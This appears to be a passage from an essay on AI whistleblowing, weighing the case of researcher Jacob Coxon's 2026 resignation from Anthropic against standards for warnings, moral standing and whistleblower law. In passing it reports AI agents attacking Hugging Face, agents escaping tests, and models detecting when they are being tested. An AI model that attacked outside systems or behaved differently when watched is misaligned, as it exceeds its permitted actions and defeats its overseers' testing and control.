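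The swine flu case may be the most useful for AI. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but officials received 107 reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and suspended the programme that December.

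Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above

135 / 3,900 ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percent. Nobody could have ruled that out in March 1976. But one of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, and the committee never properly discussed this. Other officials thought it would take too long to distribute the doses. His plan would have paid for preparation without exposing 40 million people to side effects. The AI employees who asked for tools to slow development, but not yet for a slowdown, made a similar proposal.

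### Who could have acted

Even a good warning achieves nothing unless it reaches somebody who can act on it. Lucy Deane, for example, reported what asbestos dust did to workers but had no power to ban it. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* repeats the first volume's conclusion that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more in the histories it covered than a lack of trusted information.

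The early warnings about AI were too vague to act on. Wiener gave good advice, but a minister who read him in 1960 would have had no frontier developer to regulate. Even in 2014, nobody knew which methods would lead to powerful AI. Some later critics had reasons for not speaking sooner. Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but had changed his mind. Most of the people now at risk never had any influence over AI development, and many weren't adults when Bostrom's book came out.

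The people who founded and ran the companies were best placed to act, and they knew about the warnings because they had issued some of them. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei wrote about reward hacking in 2016. Musk has warned about AI for years, and *An International Agreement* reports that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. These men still built the technology after examining its risks early, as the argument says critics should have done.

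## What should a critic do before raising an alarm?

People who tell a critic of AI "you should have done your due diligence" may mean that the warning is poorly supported, that the critic was careless in joining or backing the work, or that someone who took part in it has no right to object now. Similarly, a cook who warns diners that the chicken is undercooked may not have used a thermometer, may have taken the job without asking about the kitchen's hygiene record, and may have cooked the chicken himself. Only the missing thermometer is relevant to whether the chicken is safe to eat.

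Jacob Coxon has faced all three charges since he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

### Coxon's warning

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code. He made four main claims in the thread announcing his resignation, part of which appears in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026):

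1. The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many senior ones sound more frightened in private than in public.
2. AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic are acting irresponsibly by racing to build superintelligence that improves itself.
4. Preventing a global race may take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

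Several colleagues backed Coxon. Stanciuc reported that Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic about two weeks earlier, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) by the blogger paddo.

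These replies are good evidence for the first claim, because they come from the people whose beliefs Coxon was describing. People who disagreed had less reason to reply, though, so we can't tell how common the belief is. The replies are much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone. The colleagues have seen many of the same test results and read the same arguments, so five of them agreeing counts for far less than five independent studies would. Sceptics also suspect AI companies of playing up the danger to make their products seem powerful, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune. That may explain some warnings, but Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan does little to promote its products.

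### A standard for warnings

A critic who wants people to act on a warning should state the claim precisely, give the evidence and their level of confidence, answer the best argument against it, and say what would change their mind.

Precision matters because people interpret vague words differently. Coxon's "could" fits both a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and an even chance. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Hubinger's figure is only a personal guess, but readers can compare it with other people's.

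Coxon's critics complained most about his lack of evidence. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the journalist Forlini (2026) called his thread vague and wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders disregarding warning signs. She quoted another journalist, Taylor Lorenz, who feared that such generalities would lead to "terrible policy". James Czerniawski argued in Blaze Media that an insider in particular should be able to say which decisions endangered people and which safeguards would help.

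Coxon's own interviews gave these critics some support. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. This need not conflict with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly, because he probably meant that the race itself is irresponsible, just as two drivers racing down a motorway are behaving badly before either has hit anything. Still, a critic who raises an alarm about such a race should be able to say roughly how dangerous it is.

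Coxon did better at answering the other side. The usual defence of Anthropic is that someone less careful would otherwise build powerful AI first. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports, in Croatian, his reply that a company should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way before it tries to solve alignment in a hurry. He thought there was one, because incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies easier to reach. Forlini's complaint that he didn't say what to do about the danger is therefore a little unfair, although a possible temporary ban is still far from a bill that Congress could pass.

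The thread gives no sign of what would change Coxon's mind. Critics should state this before raising an alarm, but it is the requirement they most often skip. Without it, a warning can become impossible to refute, because the critic can treat an agent's escape from a test as proof of danger and a year without escapes as proof that the models are hiding their abilities. A critic can avoid this by naming in advance a result that would make him worry less, such as a company's monitors catching 99 of the next 100 escapes that outside testers stage.

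People who say there is no danger should meet the same standard. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the warnings irresponsible and "not grounded in science", and said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. A probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever new evidence arrives, so if Huang meant it literally, nothing could change his mind. He presumably meant that the risk is negligible. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2030. Among 8.2 billion people, that amounts to about 1.6 million expected deaths, even though many people would round the probability to zero.

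In August, Huang said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). That is consistent with his later 0% forecast, since a company can lose control of an agent without anyone dying. But on that reading, Huang agrees with much of what the advocates of pacing want. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang called for "enough predictions" five days after giving his own forecast.

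Coxon became more specific in November, when he said that AI that builds its own successors could compress decades of research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. He accused Anthropic of planning to start building such AI as early as next year and asked it to refuse, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He still gave no probability, but anyone can now ask Anthropic whether the accusation is true and check in a year what happened.

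### Secret evidence and irreversible harm

Some people think it unfair to hold critics to this standard when the developer has most of the evidence. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and publishing the details of a dangerous test might help criminals repeat it. When one side in a lawsuit destroys documents, the court may let the jury assume that they would have hurt that side's case. A developer that keeps its test results secret likewise can't complain that its critics haven't seen them. Despite her criticisms, Forlini suggests that Coxon's lack of detail may make it easier for other insiders to speak.

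There is also the argument that nobody should wait for proof of an irreversible harm. Suppose a false fire alarm costs an office $10,000 in lost work, and a timely alarm saves $1 million on average. Someone who smells smoke, and puts the chance of a fire at p, should ring the bell if

p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $10,000

which is true whenever p is above about 1 percent. If the fire would do more damage, the threshold is lower still.

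The argument against a low standard is that it is easy to abuse. Anyone can claim that a company is keeping the proof secret, and almost any fear becomes urgent if you add that it might end in extinction. If everyone in the office sounds the alarm at a 1 percent chance of danger, up to 99 in 100 alarms will be false, and people will soon ignore them. Coxon had also seen far more than most critics, which gave him less excuse for being vague.

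I think both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different parts of the standard. High stakes justify speaking up about a less likely danger, but they don't justify exaggerating how likely it is. Unlike a fire bell, a critic can give a probability and a reason, such as "there's maybe a 1 percent chance of a fire, because I smell smoke near the kitchen", and somebody can go and look. A critic can't be expected to produce secret documents, but he can describe the ones that would settle the question and ask the developer to release them. Since October he could also put the question to METR's evaluators inside Anthropic. The other three requirements don't depend on secret documents.

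### Suspicion of a campaign

Other critics of Coxon doubted that he had acted alone. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him about 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three advocates of AI regulation shared the thread within 15 minutes. David Sacks pointed to this timing on a podcast. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation linked to Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety work and has invested in Anthropic. *Follow the Power*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, defends Sacks and traces some of the advocates' funding to another early Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to post.

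It is common for people with news to brief a newspaper in advance, and for advocates to share news that helps their cause. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

His answer on Fox News is more troubling. Asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he said "Not at all". The news site Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm had been arranging interviews for him, and that it had seen an email from the firm trying to book one for the day after his resignation, 9 September (Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises the report). He may have thought the question was about his decision to resign, but if not, his answer was misleading.

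This matters only where we have to take Coxon's word for something. We don't need to trust him to know that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But his claim that executives express fear in private depends on his honesty, and a misleading answer on television is a reason to give that claim less weight. Hubinger and the others confirmed part of it in public. Townhall and Asianet Newsable both acknowledge that the doubts about Coxon's campaign don't refute his warning.

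People who dismiss warnings about AI can have ulterior motives too. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes Huang making that accusation against AI leaders who warn of doom. His company, Nvidia, was then worth $5.3 trillion, largely because of demand for AI chips, so he had a strong motive to reassure people. If we dismissed people because of their motives, we would have to ignore nearly everyone who knows much about AI.

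### What could a recruit have known?

The second charge is that critics from inside the industry should have looked into the risks before they joined. Coxon did look into them. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) describes him as a "long-time AGI doomer" who already held these fears when he joined OpenAI. If Goertzel is right, the better accusation is that Coxon took the job despite having thought about the danger.

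Someone who joined OpenAI in 2023, as Coxon did, could easily have known that serious people feared extinction, because Altman had signed a statement about it. But a recruit could not have known how well the company would monitor thousands of agents in 2026, or what governments would do. Coxon says he assumed governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary, which was optimistic but not absurd. A friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but he stayed.

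Whether ignorance excuses someone depends on how they came to be ignorant. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor didn't know of the danger, but would have if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. We blame him for not reading it, even if we disagree about whether to blame him for the blindness as well. If nobody had yet discovered the danger, we would not blame him at all.

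Coxon seems to have overlooked available information when he moved to Anthropic in 2026. He says he went there because of its reputation for safety, but in February, before he arrived, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause dangerous training. That order of events holds whether he spent four months there, as he says, or less than two, as some critics claim. A recruit who chooses an employer for its safety record should ask what would make the company stop training a model, who would decide, and whether staff may talk about it after they leave.

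Some of what changed Coxon's mind was new. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and he told Axios that models detecting when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact" of the work. A person can be excused for having joined before such facts emerged, but not for staying on without reconsidering. Coxon switched to safety research about a week before he resigned, but it didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

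Investors can make the same mistake with less excuse. Anthropic listed existential risks to humanity in its prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A buyer who complains in 2028 that nobody mentioned the danger will have failed to check what they were buying.

But the models are just as dangerous whether or not a recruit or an investor studied the risks carefully first.

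### Standing to blame

The third charge is that people who helped build AI, or made money from it, have no right to complain about it. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguished two ways to silence a critic without defending what you did. One is "look who's talking", which you might say to a friend who scolds you for speeding but speeds himself. The other is "you're involved in it yourself", which you might say to a passenger who begged you to hurry and then complains about the ticket. Both replies challenge the critic's standing, meaning his entitlement to condemn you, but neither shows that speeding is safe.

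R. Jay Wallace explains in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) why hypocrisy undermines a person's standing to blame others. When we blame others, he argues, we commit ourselves to examining our own conduct. Hypocrites expose others to blame while protecting themselves from it, as if their interests counted for more. On this view, a hypocrite can regain standing by admitting the fault and trying to put it right.

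Coxon has tested this in public. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before he was due to receive them, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him why. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People mocked him, and within days he had promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. By Wallace's standard, he admitted the fault at Stanford, and the donation, once made, will go a long way towards putting it right. It won't fully answer Cohen's other challenge, because Coxon still spent three years helping to train the models.

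Even if Coxon has no standing to blame anyone, he can still warn them. Blaming people means demanding something from them, such as an apology, and they can reasonably ask what entitles you to it. Warning them only gives them information. A man who has smoked for 40 years may be in no position to scold a teenager for smoking, but he can tell her that it damages the lungs, and his cough makes the warning more convincing.

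Coxon's thread accuses the companies of "gambling with our lives" and claims that AI will soon be able to hack anything. OpenAI might fairly reply to the accusation that he took part for three years, but that wouldn't answer his claim about hacking.

### Two theories of whistleblowing

Employees who see a danger also have to decide whether they may, or even must, tell the public. The American philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known answer in the early 1980s, in work on engineers and business ethics. He listed five conditions:

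1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to his or her immediate superior.
3. If the superior did nothing effective, the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes.

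If the first three hold, the employee may go public. If all five hold, he or she has a duty to.

Coxon had no such duty on this theory, because he produced no documents. It is less clear whether he was permitted to speak. People disagree about the first condition, and he has said little about any complaint to his superiors. But the main purpose of reporting a danger internally is to inform managers who don't know about it, and Amodei and Hubinger already shared many of his fears. A more specific complaint might still have achieved something, such as delaying a particular training run.

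Michael Davis, another American philosopher, objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that De George's theory doesn't fit some of the most admired whistleblowers. The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger the night before it broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. He later told a presidential commission what had happened, too late to prevent the harm. Davis thinks Boisjoly had a duty to speak because he would otherwise have been complicit in his employer's wrongdoing. On Davis's theory, people must reveal what they learned at work if they joined the organisation voluntarily, believe correctly and with good reason that it is doing serious wrong, and would contribute to that wrong through their work if they stayed silent. They don't need documents that would convince a stranger, or any prospect of success.

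Davis's theory fits Coxon better. He joined voluntarily, and companies keep using and building on models after the people who trained them leave. But the theory gives him a duty only if racing to build superintelligence is seriously wrong, and he and Huang disagree about that. Oddly, it also gives a safety tester no duty to tell anyone when she discovers that a model is dangerous, if her work only ever makes models safer, because she contributes nothing to the wrong. De George's theory may give her one, since she probably has the documents. So it seems sensible to use Davis's theory for the people who build the models and De George's for those who test them.

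Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say to one another. He is more like a minister who resigns over a policy. The usual question about such resignations is whether the person could have done more good by staying. At Stanford, Coxon said he had not ruled out that he would have more impact doing safety research inside a company, and that he might go back.

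### Protection for staff who speak

Until recently, people who left an AI developer weren't always free to criticise it. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of AI's dangers involve nothing illegal.

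The letter's signatories asked companies to stop punishing criticism, set up an anonymous way to report dangers to the board, regulators and independent experts, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Like De George, they thought employees should normally try other channels before publishing, if adequate ones exist.

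California's SB 53 has met some of these requests since January 2026. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Coxon trained models until about a week before he resigned, so the law would not have covered him for most of his career. It also doesn't protect posts on X. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 that would protect a wider range of AI workers, but it too mainly covers reports to authorities and employers.

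The European Union goes further, and since August 2026 its whistleblower rules have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. They normally have to report to the authorities and wait about three months for a response before they tell the public. They may go public at once if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. An engineer in Paris who found that her employer had hidden a dangerous test result from regulators could probably go straight to a newspaper. If she only thought, as Coxon does, that the whole industry was moving too fast, she would have no breach to report.
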